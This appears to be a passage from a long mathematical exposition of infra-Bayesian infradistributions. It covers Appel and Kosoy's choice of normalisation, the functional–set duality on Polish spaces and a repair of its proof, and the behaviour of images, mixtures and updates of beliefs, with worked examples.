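h₁(f) = (f(x) + f(y))/2 and h₂(f) = min( f(y)/2 + 1/2 , 3f(y) ).

The functional h₁ comes from P alone, while the two parts of h₂ come from R and from the pair ((0, 3), 0). Both functionals are normalised, and their maximal extensions are given by the same formulas for all payoffs. At (3, 1), the extension of h₁ equals 2 and the extension of h₂ equals min(1, 3) = 1, so the minimum of the extensions is 1.

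Now take the minimum first. For payoffs between 0 and 1, R never has a lower value than P, so

min(h₁(f), h₂(f)) = min( (f(x) + f(y))/2 , 3f(y) ).

The formula no longer contains R, and the maximal extension of this functional has the value min(2, 3) = 2 at (3, 1). R was necessary to describe h₂ alone, so the extension of h₂ included it. But when h₂ was combined with h₁ on [0, 1] before extending, P made R redundant.

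The minimum of two infradistributions represents the belief of an agent that thinks either might be right and has no probabilities for them. An agent that combines beliefs this way and later considers larger payoffs therefore cannot always store its beliefs only for functions with values in [0, 1] and recover the missing values from the maximal extension.

### Why Appel and Kosoy changed the definition

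A reader of the August 2020 version asked why it used sa-measures, since the minimal points had to be a-measures anyway. Appel replied that adding a-measures alone doesn't reach every a-measure that is safe to add. P and R illustrate this. He conceded that the set would still determine the belief if one discarded the signed measures at the end, because it would contain all the minimal points. But it would no longer be the set that the convex conjugate gives.

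He also considered adding only a-measures, which would correspond to using all nonnegative functions. He objected that if payoffs have no upper limit, there is no particular reason to normalise by requiring that 1 has the value 1 instead of requiring that 10 has the value 10. The P, Q functional meets only the first requirement, since h(1) = 1 but h(10) = 7.75. Appel recalled that he and Kosoy had changed their minds about three times over which upper completion to use.

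When they did move to all bounded functions, the disadvantages they listed included that the new functional specifies values an agent with payoffs in [0, 1] will never need, and that normalisation is again somewhat arbitrary. On [0, 1], normalisation gives the worst possible payoff the value 0 and the best the value 1, but in the larger class neither the constant 0 nor the constant 1 is the worst or the best. They mentioned two alternative normalisations, which set h(−1) = −1 or require h(c), as a function of the constant c, to have slope 1 at c = 0.

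The choice of normalisation can determine whether an update needs rescaling. In the earlier update with z worth 0, Appel and Kosoy's normalisation multiplied the pairs ((1/2, 1/2), 0) and ((3/4, 0), 0) by 4/3. The first alternative would leave these pairs unchanged, because their worst-case value for the constant function −1 is already −1. Appel and Kosoy kept the old normalisation because they had not found a better one.

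Their remaining objection concerned what they call isotonic infradistributions, which are closely tied to proper scoring rules. A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the forecast and the outcome, and it is proper if an honest forecast maximises the expected payment. They reported that isotonic infradistributions work well only for payoffs in [0, 1], but did not develop the concept further.

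Despite these costs, the larger class has two advantages. First, it allows expectations of any bounded function, as ordinary probability theory does. Appel and Kosoy wanted infradistributions to generalise probability theory without giving anything up, and many quantities in probability theory don't lie between 0 and 1. Second, the sets contain only a-measures, which makes minimal points easy to find. This also removes the difficulty with the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, which correctly describes weak convergence for non-negative measures but not for signed ones.

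They gave most weight to the third advantage, that operations on infradistributions behave better. One such operation is the supremum, the lowest infradistribution that is at least as high as both of two given ones. It combines the information in the two beliefs, and its set is the intersection of their sets.

Suppose one belief is certain of x and the other is certain of y. Their functionals are f(x) and f(y), and they contradict each other. For payoffs in [0, 1], they nevertheless have a supremum:

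min( f(x) + f(y) , 1 ).

This functional is concave, monotone, normalised and Lipschitz, so it counts as an infradistribution. But it assigns the value 1 to a guaranteed payoff of 1/2. Concavity forces this, because the value must be at least 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and (1/2, 1/2) is halfway between them.

When all bounded functions are allowed, the same two contradictory beliefs have no supremum, so they cannot be combined. A concave functional at least as high as both would have a value of at least t at (t, −t) and at (−t, t) for every t. By concavity, its value at (0, 0) would also be at least t for every t, which is impossible for a real number. In the corresponding sets, every pair for the first belief has measure δₓ and every pair for the second has measure δ_y, so the intersection is empty.

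The free product improves in the same way. It uses a supremum to combine beliefs about two separate quantities without assuming anything about how they are related. Appel wrote that he spent a month trying to make these operations work properly for payoffs in [0, 1] before giving up and changing the definition.

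## Does the correspondence survive on non-compact spaces and for discontinuous functions?

The recovery proof assumed a compact space of outcomes, which excludes some simple cases. The number of times an agent has to toss a coin before it lands heads can be any natural number, and the natural numbers are not compact. An agent can also start with a compact space and end up with a non-compact one after updating. Suppose the outcome x lies in [0, 1], and the agent makes an observation whose probability is x. The observation rules out 0 and leaves (0, 1], which is not compact because the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... converges to the missing point 0.

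In August 2020 Appel and Kosoy put such endpoints back after an update. In December they extended the theory to Polish spaces instead. A Polish space has a countable set of points arbitrarily close to every other point, and its topology comes from a complete metric. A metric is complete if every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another converges to a point in the space. The natural numbers, the real line and every compact metric space are Polish, but the rational numbers are not. The interval without 0 is Polish too. It isn't complete under the usual distance, but it is under the distance |1/x − 1/y|, which has the same convergent sequences and moves the missing endpoint infinitely far away.

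### Expectations that no measure gives

A payoff function on the natural numbers is a bounded sequence f(1), f(2), f(3), ..., and every such sequence is continuous. Let

h(f) = lim inf f(n),

the smallest limit of any convergent subsequence. This functional is concave, monotone and normalised, and its Lipschitz constant is 1. On a compact space it would be an infradistribution, but on the natural numbers no a-measure lies on or above it. To see this, suppose (m, b) did. Let f be 0 up to k and t afterwards. Then h(f) = t, so

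t·m({k+1, k+2, ...}) + b ≥ t for every t > 0.

Dividing by t and letting t go to infinity, we find that m puts weight at least 1 beyond k. This would have to hold for every k, but the weight a finite measure puts beyond k goes to 0 as k grows, so the recovered set is empty.

For payoffs between 0 and 1, the recovered set isn't empty, because it contains the pair (0, 1), but it is no more useful. If we change any payoff function f to 1 at every number above k, the changed function has lim inf 1, so every pair in the set gives it a value of at least 1. As k grows, this value converges to the same pair's value for f, so the worst case over the recovered set is 1 for every payoff function, including the constant 0.

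The recovery proof used the Riesz–Markov–Kakutani theorem, by which every continuous linear functional on the payoff functions is the integral against some signed measure. The theorem requires compactness. A counterexample on the natural numbers uses a non-principal ultrafilter, which classifies every set of natural numbers as large or small. For every set, either it or its complement is large, but not both. Any set that contains a large set is large, the intersection of two large sets is large, and every finite set is small. Such a classification exists by the axiom of choice. For each bounded f, there is exactly one number r such that, for every ε > 0, the numbers n with f(n) within ε of r form a large set. This r is called the limit of f along the ultrafilter.

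The limit is linear and monotone, and it maps the constant function 1 to 1. If it came from a measure, the weights of all the numbers would add up to 1. But each number would have weight 0, since the function that is 1 at that number and 0 elsewhere has limit 0. The limit corresponds only to a finitely additive measure, whose weights are guaranteed to add up only over finitely many disjoint sets.

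Write C_b(X) for the space of bounded continuous functions on X. In their December 2020 proof, Appel and Kosoy assume that, for every Polish space X, every continuous linear functional on C_b(X) is given by a signed measure. This is false for the natural numbers, so the step needs repair. In *Monetary Utility Functions on C_b(X) Spaces*, Delbaen (2022) identifies the existence of functionals not given by measures as the main difficulty in proving a representation theorem of this kind. Appel and Kosoy also remark that converting a functional to its set and back recovers the functional whenever it is continuous and concave. The lim inf functional is continuous and concave, but it is not recovered.

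The gap affects only that round trip. When we start from a set, we separate points in the space of measures and offsets. In the weak topology, the continuous linear functionals on that space come from bounded continuous functions, whether or not X is compact.

### The extra condition

The theorem itself excludes the lim inf functional, because Appel and Kosoy had added a condition to each side of the duality. A functional h has compact almost-support if for every ε > 0 there is a compact set C such that any two functions f and f′ that agree on C satisfy

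|h(f) − h(f′)| ≤ ε·d(f, f′),

where d(f, f′) is again the largest difference between them. A set H has projected compactness if the measures that occur in its pairs, with the offsets ignored, all lie in one compact set of measures.

Suppose the agent knows that the coin's probability of heads is between 1/4 and 1/2. The probability that the first heads takes more than k tosses is then at most (3/4)^k, which is below 1/100 for k = 17. Changing the payoffs beyond the 17th toss by at most d changes the worst-case value by less than d/100, so the first 17 numbers serve as C for ε = 1/100. If the agent knows only that heads has some positive probability, no finite set works as C. A bet that pays 0 for up to k tosses and −1 for more has a worst-case value of −1 for every k, although it agrees with the constant 0 on the first k numbers.

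Theorem 1 of December 2020 states that, on a Polish space X, the same two formulas as before convert between functionals and sets of a-measures, and that each formula is the inverse of the other. The functionals are concave, monotone, normalised and Lipschitz on C_b(X), and have compact almost-support. The sets are closed, convex, normalised and unchanged by raising offsets, and have projected compactness. If X is compact, compact almost-support always holds, because we can take C to be the whole space.

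### Repairing the proof

Let h be a functional of the kind in Theorem 1, and let φ(f) + b be a continuous affine function that is at least h on all of C_b(X). Hahn–Banach gives one that equals h at any f we choose. We have to show that compact almost-support is enough to ensure that φ comes from a measure. Since h is monotone, φ is nonnegative on nonnegative functions.

Fix ε > 0, let C be the compact set that goes with it, and let g be a function that vanishes on C. Write ‖g‖ for the largest absolute value of g. For every t > 0 the function −tg agrees with 0 on C, so h(−tg) ≥ −εt‖g‖. Since the affine function lies on or above h,

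−t·φ(g) + b ≥ −εt‖g‖.

Dividing by t and letting t go to infinity gives φ(g) ≤ ε‖g‖. The same argument for −g gives φ(g) ≥ −ε‖g‖, so

|φ(g)| ≤ ε‖g‖ whenever g vanishes on C.

The limit along a non-principal ultrafilter on the natural numbers fails this test. Every compact set of natural numbers is finite, and a function that is 0 on a finite set and 1 elsewhere has limit 1, even though it agrees on that set with the zero function, whose limit is 0.

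By the Daniell–Stone theorem, φ comes from a countably additive measure if φ(fₙ) converges to 0 whenever the functions fₙ decrease to 0 at every outcome. On the compact set C the decrease is uniform, by Dini's theorem, so for any δ > 0 the functions are eventually at most δ there. From then on fₙ is at most δ + gₙ, where gₙ = max(fₙ − δ, 0) vanishes on C. Therefore

φ(fₙ) ≤ δ·φ(1) + ε‖f₁‖,

and both terms can be as small as we like. So φ is the integral against a measure m, the pair (m, b) belongs to the recovered set, and its value at the chosen f is exactly h(f). The worst case over the recovered set is h, and the theorem as Appel and Kosoy stated it is true.

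The inequality also gives projected compactness. It implies that m has at most ε of its weight outside C, with the same C for every pair in the set, and the Lipschitz condition bounds the scales. By Prokhorov's theorem, the measures lie in a compact set exactly when these two conditions hold. Conversely, if every measure in the set has at most ε of its weight outside C, then changing f outside C by at most d changes every pair's value, and therefore the worst case, by at most εd.

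Research in mathematical finance supports the repaired theorem. *Representation of increasing convex functionals with countably additive measures* (Cheridito, Kupper and Tangpi, 2015) covers convex functionals, so its results apply to h′(f) = −h(−f), the function in the recovery formula. One result, restated for h, is that h is a minimum over countably additive measures with offsets if h(fₙ) converges to h(f) whenever fₙ increases to f at every outcome. An infradistribution on a Polish space has this property. If f − fₙ is at most δ on C, then max(fₙ, f − δ) agrees with fₙ on C and is within δ of f everywhere. Therefore h(f) and h(fₙ) differ by at most Lδ + ε‖f − f₁‖, where L is the Lipschitz constant of h.

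### Beliefs that the condition excludes

An agent that knows nothing about a natural number n values each bet at

h(f) = inf f(n).

This is the infimum of the expectations under all probability distributions on the natural numbers, because the point masses alone give the same infimum. The recovered set consists of all those distributions paired with every offset of at least 0, and its worst case is h again. But h doesn't have compact almost-support, because changing the constant function 0 to −1 at a single number outside any given finite set lowers its value under h from 0 to −1. Appel and Kosoy describe their condition as ruling out too much Knightian uncertainty, and it rules out h, which represents total ignorance about a natural number.

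In this example the infimum may not be attained. If f(n) = 1/n, the worst-case expectation is 0, but every countably additive distribution gives f a positive expectation. Cheridito and colleagues discuss the corresponding case of a supremum that no number attains, and show which finitely additive measures attain it. Here, f is at least 1/k on the first k numbers, so a finitely additive probability measure can give f expectation 0 only if it gives those numbers total weight 0, for every k. The measures that attain the worst case therefore put no weight on any finite set, like the one from the ultrafilter.

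Compact almost-support also excludes some beliefs whose worst case is always attained. Let μ be the standard Gaussian distribution on the real line, and let

h(f) = −log E[e^(−f)],

where the expectation is under μ. This functional is concave, monotone and C-additive, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. To find its set, write D(ν, μ) for the relative entropy of a distribution ν with respect to μ, which is the expectation under ν of the logarithm of ν's density relative to μ. It is never negative, and it is 0 only if the two distributions are the same. Given f, let ν_f be the distribution with density e^(−f)/E[e^(−f)] relative to μ. For any ν with finite relative entropy,

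0 ≤ D(ν, ν_f) = D(ν, μ) + ν(f) − h(f).

For every f, ν(f) + D(ν, μ) is at least h(f), with equality at ν = ν_f. By the Donsker–Varadhan formula, D(ν, μ) is also the smallest offset b for which ν(f) + b is at least h(f) for every f. The recovered set therefore consists of all pairs (ν, b) where ν is a probability distribution and b is at least its relative entropy D(ν, μ).

This functional fails the condition because its set contains distributions concentrated arbitrarily far from the origin. The Gaussian with mean n and variance 1, for example, is in the set with offset n²/2. Murphy will choose such a distribution if the payoff there is low enough to outweigh the offset. The interval from −5 to 5 contains all but about 6 parts in 10 million of μ's weight. If f is 0 on that interval and drops steeply to −1 outside it, the functional's value at f is within a millionth of 0. But if f drops to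 −100, the value is about −85.6. As the loss grows, the ratio of the change in value to the change in payoff approaches 1, and the same happens for every other compact set.

For payoffs between 0 and 1, this belief would satisfy the condition. Each ν_f then gives any region at most e times the weight that μ gives it, so a compact set containing almost all of μ's weight also contains almost all of the weight of every ν_f.

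### The exact condition for a set of measures to exist

Compact almost-support is therefore sufficient for a functional to come from a set of countably additive measures, but not necessary. Nendel (2022), in *Lower semicontinuity of monotone functionals in the mixed topology on C_b*, gives a necessary and sufficient condition. A concave, monotone functional h on a Polish space is an infimum over countably additive measures with offsets exactly when h(fₙ) converges to h(f) for every sequence fₙ that decreases to f at each outcome. According to Nendel, whether this condition suffices on every Polish space was an open question for almost a decade. *Convex Increasing Functionals on C_b(X) Spaces* (2022) proves that it does, in the equivalent form for convex functionals and increasing sequences.

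One direction is easy. If a sequence of functions decreases to a limit, its integrals against each measure decrease to the integral of the limit, so the infimum of the integrals over the set of measures decreases to the infimum for the limit. The lim inf functional does not have this property, because the functions that are 0 up to k and 1 afterwards decrease to 0 as k grows, but each has lim inf 1. The infimum over the natural numbers and the Gaussian example do.

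Delbaen proved the other direction for C-additive functionals by adding points to X to make it a compact metric space K. For the natural numbers we can add a single point ∞, and the continuous functions on K are the convergent sequences. The compact duality applies to K and gives a set of distributions, some of which may put weight on the added points. For the infimum over the natural numbers, the set contains every distribution on K. We can discard those with weight at ∞ because they are limits of the others. For example, the point mass at ∞ is the limit of the point masses at 1, 2, 3 and so on. For the lim inf functional, the set contains only the point mass at ∞, so discarding it leaves the set empty.

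In general, the added points form a countable union of compact pieces. Delbaen shows that, if the functional is continuous along decreasing sequences, the pairs whose distribution gives any particular piece weight less than ε are dense among all the pairs. By the Baire category theorem, the pairs that give no weight to any of the pieces are also dense, so they give each function that extends continuously to K the same worst case as the full set does. Every other bounded continuous function is the limit of a decreasing sequence of such functions, so the continuity assumption extends the result to it.

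### What Appel later corrected

Appel later found the gap in the December 2020 proof, with the lim inf functional as the counterexample. He wrote that he had used the wrong topology on the bounded functions. His repaired duality adds the condition the proof lacked, continuity along decreasing families of functions, which Nendel's theorem also uses.

He also weakened compact almost-support by letting the compact set depend on a bound r for the payoffs as well as on ε. If two functions have payoffs between −r and r and agree on the set, their expectations must be within ε of each other. The Gaussian belief satisfies this weaker condition. For payoffs between −100 and 100 and ε = 1/100, the interval from −21 to 21 is large enough, because ν_f's weights are at most e^200 times μ's, and the weight μ leaves outside the interval is small enough to offset that factor. For the sets, projected compactness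 now applies separately to the part below each upper bound on the offset. For example, the shifted Gaussians with offsets of at most 50 have means between −10 and 10.

Total ignorance about a natural number still fails, because its distributions all have offset 0 and can escape to infinity without any increase in offset. Total ignorance does come from a set of measures, but that set is too large for the compactness arguments that Appel and Kosoy's other proofs rely on.

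Appel gave these results without proofs, which he said ran to 115 pages and were available on request. Nendel independently proves a close counterpart of the weakened condition. A concave, monotone functional is continuous along increasing sequences if and only if, for every r and ε, there are a compact set C and a number M such that the functional's values at any two payoffs f and f′ between −r and r differ by at most M times the largest difference between f and f′ on C, plus ε. When f and f′ agree on C, this bound reduces to ε, which is Appel's condition.

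The revised definition also requires a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and replaces normalisation with the requirement that h(0) be at least 0. It admits the functional that is +∞ everywhere, which corresponds to the empty set. Contradictory beliefs, such as certainty of x and certainty of y, can therefore now be combined, and the result is this functional.

### Payoffs that jump

A bet that pays 1 if a real-valued outcome is greater than 0, and nothing otherwise, has no expectation in Appel and Kosoy's theory, because its payoff function jumps at 0. Likewise, the agent can update on an event only if the function that is 1 on the event and 0 elsewhere is continuous. On the real line, only the whole line and the empty set satisfy this condition. To learn that the outcome is greater than 0, the agent has to use a continuous likelihood that rises steeply from 0 to 1.

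Ordinary probability theory takes expectations of bounded measurable functions, which include functions with jumps like this one. Duality still holds if we allow all of them, but with finitely additive measures. Cheridito and colleagues note that standard convex duality represents every real-valued functional of this kind without an extra continuity condition, and that the worst case is always attained.

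Once discontinuous functions are allowed, compactness of X no longer excludes the unwanted measures. In the earlier example of point masses at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, the function that is 0 at the point 1 and 1 everywhere else is measurable, so it separates the point mass at 1 from the others. The set now contains a finitely additive measure that sends each function to the limit of its values at these points along a non-principal ultrafilter. This measure gives the value 1 to the function above, but agrees with the point mass at 1 on all continuous functions.

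The example also shows that a functional on the continuous functions doesn't determine the worst-case expectation of a discontinuous function. Adding the point mass at 1 to the set of mixtures of point masses below 1 doesn't change the worst-case expectation of any continuous function, but it lowers that of the separating function from 1 to 0. Delbaen likewise observes that extensions from continuous to bounded Borel functions on a Polish space are usually not unique.

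For bounded measurable functions, continuity along decreasing sequences no longer guarantees countably additive measures. Nendel cites a functional on these functions that has this continuity, although no countably additive measure lies on or above it. Continuity along increasing sequences is enough, but it excludes many ordinary beliefs. One example is total ignorance about a point between 0 and 1. If a bet pays 0 on the open interval from 0 to 1/n and 1 elsewhere, its payoff at every point increases to 1 as n grows, but its expectation under total ignorance, which is the worst-case payoff, stays at 0. Cheridito and colleagues obtain countably additive measures for measurable functions under their own variants of continuity along monotone sequences.

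Appel and Kosoy considered the measurable version and decided against it. They thought it could probably be made to work, but they would have had to recheck all their proofs for finitely additive measures, for which many textbook results are unavailable.

### Exchanging measures and functions

The integral m(f) is linear in the measure as well as in the function, so we can also run the duality with their roles exchanged. Appel calls the resulting objects infrafunctions. An infrafunction is a concave functional F that takes a measure and returns a number, or equivalently a set of pairs (f, b) of a continuous function and a constant, with

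F(m) = inf { m(f) + b : (f, b) in the set }.

An infradistribution pairs each payoff function with its worst-case distribution, and an infrafunction does the reverse, pairing each distribution with its worst-case payoff function. In one example, an agent chooses heads or tails and wins 1 unless an opponent guesses its choice. Its payoff function is (1, 0) if the opponent guesses tails and (0, 1) if the opponent guesses heads. If the agent chooses heads with probability p, its worst-case expected payoff is min(p, 1 − p), which is 0 for either definite choice and 1/2 for a fair coin toss. Appel suggests that infrafunctions capture every case in which a randomised choice is better than a definite one. The later post *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* lists several reasons to want an agent to randomise, including exploration and spreading its choice over several promising plans.

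If F is defined only on probability distributions, the constants are unnecessary, because μ(f) + b is the expectation of f + b. Appel's duality theorem for this case matches concave, upper semicontinuous functionals with closed, convex, upper-complete sets of continuous functions. Non-compact spaces cause less trouble here than for infradistributions, because in the weak topology every continuous linear functional on the signed measures is integration against a bounded continuous function. The separation argument therefore gives a function directly.

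Appel and Kosoy found another limit of the original proof when they brought the theory into domain theory, a branch of computer science that orders partial results by how much information they contain. Payoff functions there may take the value +∞. They can be added and multiplied by positive numbers but not subtracted, so they form a cone rather than a vector space, and the usual Hahn–Banach theorem doesn't apply. Appel reported that the duality proof did not carry over for this reason. He later adapted Walter Roth's version of Hahn–Banach for cones, which gives an affine functional between a concave functional and a convex one above it. He used it to recover the duality for a class of domains, where each infradistribution is again the infimum of the affine functionals on or above it.

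## Why are proofs often shorter with functionals, and when are sets better?

Since each form determines the other, we can prove a fact about infradistributions in whichever form is easier. To show that two functionals are equal, we only have to show that they have the same value at every payoff function. Sets take more work because different sets can have the same expectations, so we have to complete both before comparing them, and most operations on sets produce results that still need completing. Appel and Kosoy therefore usually define an operation on functionals first. Some operations, such as combining the information in two beliefs, are still much simpler on sets.

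### The image of a belief

An agent may care only about some feature of the outcome, such as the colour of a ball but not its number. A continuous map g from X to another compact metric space Y assigns this feature to each outcome. A payoff function f on Y then gives a payoff function f∘g on X, whose value at x is f(g(x)). If h is the agent's belief about X, its belief about the feature is the functional that sends f to h(f∘g). This functional is called the image of h under g, and the proof that it inherits each property of h is short.

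| Property of the image | Reason |
|---|---|
| Concave | (pf + (1 − p)f′)∘g = p(f∘g) + (1 − p)(f′∘g) |
| Monotone | If f ≥ f′ everywhere on Y, then f∘g ≥ f′∘g everywhere on X |
| Normalised | Composing a constant with g gives the same constant |
| Uniformly continuous or Lipschitz | f∘g and f′∘g differ by at most as much as f and f′ |

On Polish spaces, the image must also have compact almost-support. If a compact set C is an almost-support for h, then g(C) is compact and is an almost-support for the image, because when two functions agree on g(C), their compositions with g agree on C.

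With sets, the natural guess is to move the weight of each pair (m, b) along g and keep the offset. The moved measure, g∗m, gives each region of Y the weight that m gives to the outcomes g sends there. Then (g∗m)(f) = m(f∘g), so the new pairs have the right expectations. They also form a convex set, since moving weight is linear. We still have to show that the set is closed and upper-complete.

Suppose a sequence of moved pairs converges. Each comes from a pair in H with the same values at the constants 0 and 1. These values stay bounded, so the original pairs lie in a compact set, and some subsequence converges to a pair in H. Moving the weight is continuous, so it sends this limit to the limit of the moved pairs. The set of moved pairs is therefore closed.

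Moving every pair in a set along a map g may produce a set that is not upper-complete. For example, suppose X has the single outcome x, Y has the outcomes x and y, and g sends x to x. None of the moved pairs has any weight at y, but an upper-complete set would include pairs that do, because adding weight there can never lower an expectation. We therefore have to take the upper completion again.

If g reaches every point of Y, no new completion is necessary, but proving this takes another step. For each point of Y, we choose a point of X that g sends to it, and use these choices to carry any sa-measure on Y back to an sa-measure on X. We can then add the sa-measure on X before applying g, instead of adding the one on Y afterwards. On an infinite space, the choice has to be measurable so that the weight carried back is still a measure. Appel and Kosoy get such a choice from the Kuratowski–Ryll-Nardzewski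 selection theorem.

The conditions on minimal points are harder to check after applying the map, because a minimal point may stop being minimal. In the example with P = ((1/2, 1/2), 0) and Q = ((3/4, 0), 1/4), let g merge x and y. P becomes (1, 0) and Q becomes (3/4, 1/4). The image of Q is the image of P plus the sa-measure (−1/4, 1/4), so it is no longer minimal. With the functional, we only have to check that h(c, c) = c. Appel and Kosoy use the functional at this point even in their proof on the set side. Once they know that the set is closed, convex and upper-complete, they check that the functional is monotone and normalised, and the duality theorem then gives them the conditions on the minimal points.

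### Mixing beliefs

An agent with several hypotheses may have a probability for each, even if each hypothesis is itself an infradistribution. If the i-th hypothesis has probability ζᵢ and functional hᵢ, the mixture has the value

ζ₁h₁(f) + ζ₂h₂(f) + ...

An average of concave, monotone, normalised functionals has the same three properties. If each functional is also uniformly continuous, so is the average, because the hypotheses far down the list have little total probability and none of their values can change by more than 1.

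With sets, Murphy chooses one pair from each Hᵢ, and the mixture contains the averages of all such choices. Murphy can't change the probabilities, and the choice from one set doesn't restrict the choice from another, so the lowest average is the average of the lowest values, as required.

Proving that this set is closed is harder for an infinite list of hypotheses, and Appel called the step a nightmare. Suppose that averages M₁, M₂, ... converge to M. The value of an sa-measure at any payoff function is nonnegative, so if the averages have values of at most k at the constant 1, the pair chosen from Hᵢ has a value of at most k/ζᵢ. The offsets are bounded in the same way. For each i, the chosen pairs therefore stay in a compact set, so we can pass to a subsequence along which the choices from every Hᵢ converge.

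The limits may not average to M. Suppose there is a single outcome, every hypothesis is h(c) = c, and the i-th hypothesis has probability 1/2^i. For the n-th average, choose (1 + 2ⁿ, 0) from the n-th set and (1, 0) from all the others. The extra weight of 2ⁿ is multiplied by the probability 1/2ⁿ, so every average is (2, 0). But the extra weight moves to a later set each time, so the choice from any particular set is eventually always (1, 0), and the limits average to (1, 0).

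Upper completion restores it. At each f, the limit of any finite part of the average is at most M(f), so the average of the limits is too. M minus that average is therefore an sa-measure S. Adding S/ζ₁ to the pair chosen from H₁ gives another pair in H₁, and the new average is M.

Now suppose that the agent wants the image of a mixture. It could mix its hypotheses first and then apply g, or apply g to each hypothesis and then mix. Appel and Kosoy's Proposition 12 says that the two results are the same. With functionals the proof takes two lines. Write h for the mixture and kᵢ for the image of hᵢ. Then

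h(f∘g) = ζ₁h₁(f∘g) + ζ₂h₂(f∘g) + ...
= ζ₁k₁(f) + ζ₂k₂(f) + ...

The first line is the image of the mixture and the second is the mixture of the images. The map g changes the payoff function before any hypothesis is applied to it, and mixing averages the values afterwards, so the order of the two operations doesn't affect the result.

A proof using sets would have to show that moving weight along g before taking an infinite sum gives the same result as moving it afterward. It would also have to show that taking the upper completion once, after mixing, adds the same pairs as taking the upper completion of each hypothesis before mixing. Both resulting sets would have to be closed, because otherwise one might contain limits that the other lacked.

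These examples follow Appel and Kosoy's usual method, which is to define an operation on functionals, where its properties are easy to check, and then guess what it does to the pairs. If the guessed set has the right expectations, taking its closed convex hull and upper completion gives the set they want, because only one completed set has those expectations.

The infimum of two beliefs shows that a guessed set only needs to give the right functional. Here the functional is min(h₁(f), h₂(f)), and the union of the two sets gives it because the lowest value over a union is the lower of the two lowest values. The union usually isn't convex, but taking its convex hull adds the missing mixtures without changing the functional.

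### An update with three outcomes

Suppose the outcomes are a, b and c, and the agent's credal set consists of all mixtures of

μ = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and ν = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6).

The agent learns that the outcome is a or b. To update, it needs an off-event function u, which gives the value the agent assigns to outcomes the observation has ruled out. Here only c is ruled out, so the agent needs just the number u(c).

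If u(c) = 0, the expectation before rescaling is

h(f(a), f(b), 0) = min( 0.6f(a) + 0.2f(b) , 0.1f(a) + 0.3f(b) ).

This is 0 when f is 0 everywhere and 0.4 when f is 1 at both remaining outcomes. Dividing by 0.4 gives

min( 1.5f(a) + 0.5f(b) , 0.25f(a) + 0.75f(b) ).

If u(c) = 1, the agent adds 0.2 to the first expression and 0.6 to the second. The smaller of the two is now 0.2 when f is 0 everywhere and 1 when f is 1 everywhere. Subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.8 gives

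min( 0.75f(a) + 0.25f(b) , 0.125f(a) + 0.375f(b) + 0.5 ).

The agent could also condition each distribution separately, which many people would try first. Then μ becomes (0.75, 0.25), ν becomes (0.25, 0.75), and u(c) has no effect.

| Payoffs (f(a), f(b)) | With u(c) = 0 | With u(c) = 1 | Conditioning separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
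| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent prefers the bet on b if c was worth 0 and the bet on a if c was worth 1. After conditioning separately, it is indifferent.

Both infra-Bayesian updates agree with the agent's earlier plans because renormalising cannot reverse a preference, but conditioning μ and ν separately can. Suppose c is worth 0 and the bet on b pays only 0.9. Before the observation, the worst-case value is 0.1 for the bet on a and 0.18 for the bet on b, so the agent plans to bet on b. After separate conditioning, the values are 0.25 and 0.225, so it bets on a instead. Separate conditioning divides μ's values by 0.8 and ν's by 0.4, which doubles the values under ν relative to those under μ, whereas the infra-Bayesian update divides both by the same number.

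Neither updated belief is crisp, although the agent began with an ordinary credal set. With u(c) = 0, the first expression comes from a measure with scale 2, and we can't discard it because it is lower than the second whenever f(b) is more than five times f(a). Adding 1/2 to every payoff would raise a crisp functional by 1/2, but it raises this one by 0.625, from 0.25 at (0, 1/2) to 0.875 at (1/2, 1). With u(c) = 1, the second expression has an offset of 0.5. Halving the bet on a lowers the bet's value from 0.625 to 0.375, whereas a crisp functional would halve it.

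An observation can also be less than certain to occur under an outcome that remains possible. Let L(x) be the probability that outcome x would have produced it, and suppose that L is continuous. The agent then evaluates the blended payoff function

f̃ = L·f + (1 − L)·u,

which equals f where the observation was certain and u where it was impossible. The update of h is h(f̃), shifted and rescaled to have the value 0 at f = 0 and the value 1 at f = 1. Blending preserves mixtures and order, and it never increases the distance between two payoff functions. The updated functional is therefore concave, monotone and uniformly continuous.

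On sets, the update scales the measure m by L and adds m((1 − L)u) to the offset. For μ and ν this is the arithmetic we have just done. In general, the set may lose some of its limits. Let

h(f) = f(x)/2 + √(f(x)f(y))/2,

and suppose the agent learns x, with y worth 0. Before rescaling, the expectation is f(x)/2, so the updated set should contain the pair (1/2, 0). A pair in H that became (1/2, 0) would have weight 1/2 at x, some weight k at y, and offset 0. At the payoffs (1, t) its value would be 1/2 + kt, while h is 1/2 + √t/2, which is larger for small positive t. No such pair belongs to H. The weights at x can come as close to 1/2 as we like only if the weights at y grow without limit, and the update deletes those. We have to take the closure to recover the missing pair, while the functional needed no repair.

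### Updating a prior, and updating twice

The functional form also gives a short proof of a version of Bayes' rule. Suppose that the agent has a mixture of hypotheses hᵢ with probabilities ζᵢ. Let Pᵢ be the amount by which hᵢ(f̃) rises when f goes from the constant 0 to the constant 1. By the definition of the update,

hᵢ(f̃) = hᵢ((1 − L)u) + Pᵢ · (updated hᵢ)(f).

If we average both sides, subtract the constant and rescale, we get a mixture of the updated hypotheses in which the i-th has probability proportional to ζᵢPᵢ. For ordinary distributions, Pᵢ is the probability of the observation under the i-th hypothesis, so this is Bayes' rule.

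Let the first hypothesis be the belief built from μ and ν, and let the second be the single distribution (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). Each has prior probability 1/2, and the agent again learns "a or b". The second hypothesis has P = 0.6 for any value of u(c). The first has P = 0.4 if u(c) = 0 and P = 0.8 if u(c) = 1, so its posterior probability is 0.4 in the first case and 4/7 in the second. Whether the observation counts for or against the first hypothesis therefore depends on how much the agent would have valued c.

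A hypothesis with Pᵢ = 0 can't be updated alone, but in a mixture it gets posterior probability 0. The mixture can therefore be updated if at least one hypothesis with positive prior probability has Pᵢ > 0.

Now let the agent make two observations, with likelihoods L and L′, and use the same off-event function u for both. The second update blends f with u using L′. To express the result in terms of the original belief, we have to blend again using L:

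L·(L′f + (1 − L′)u) + (1 − L)u = LL′f + (1 − LL′)u.

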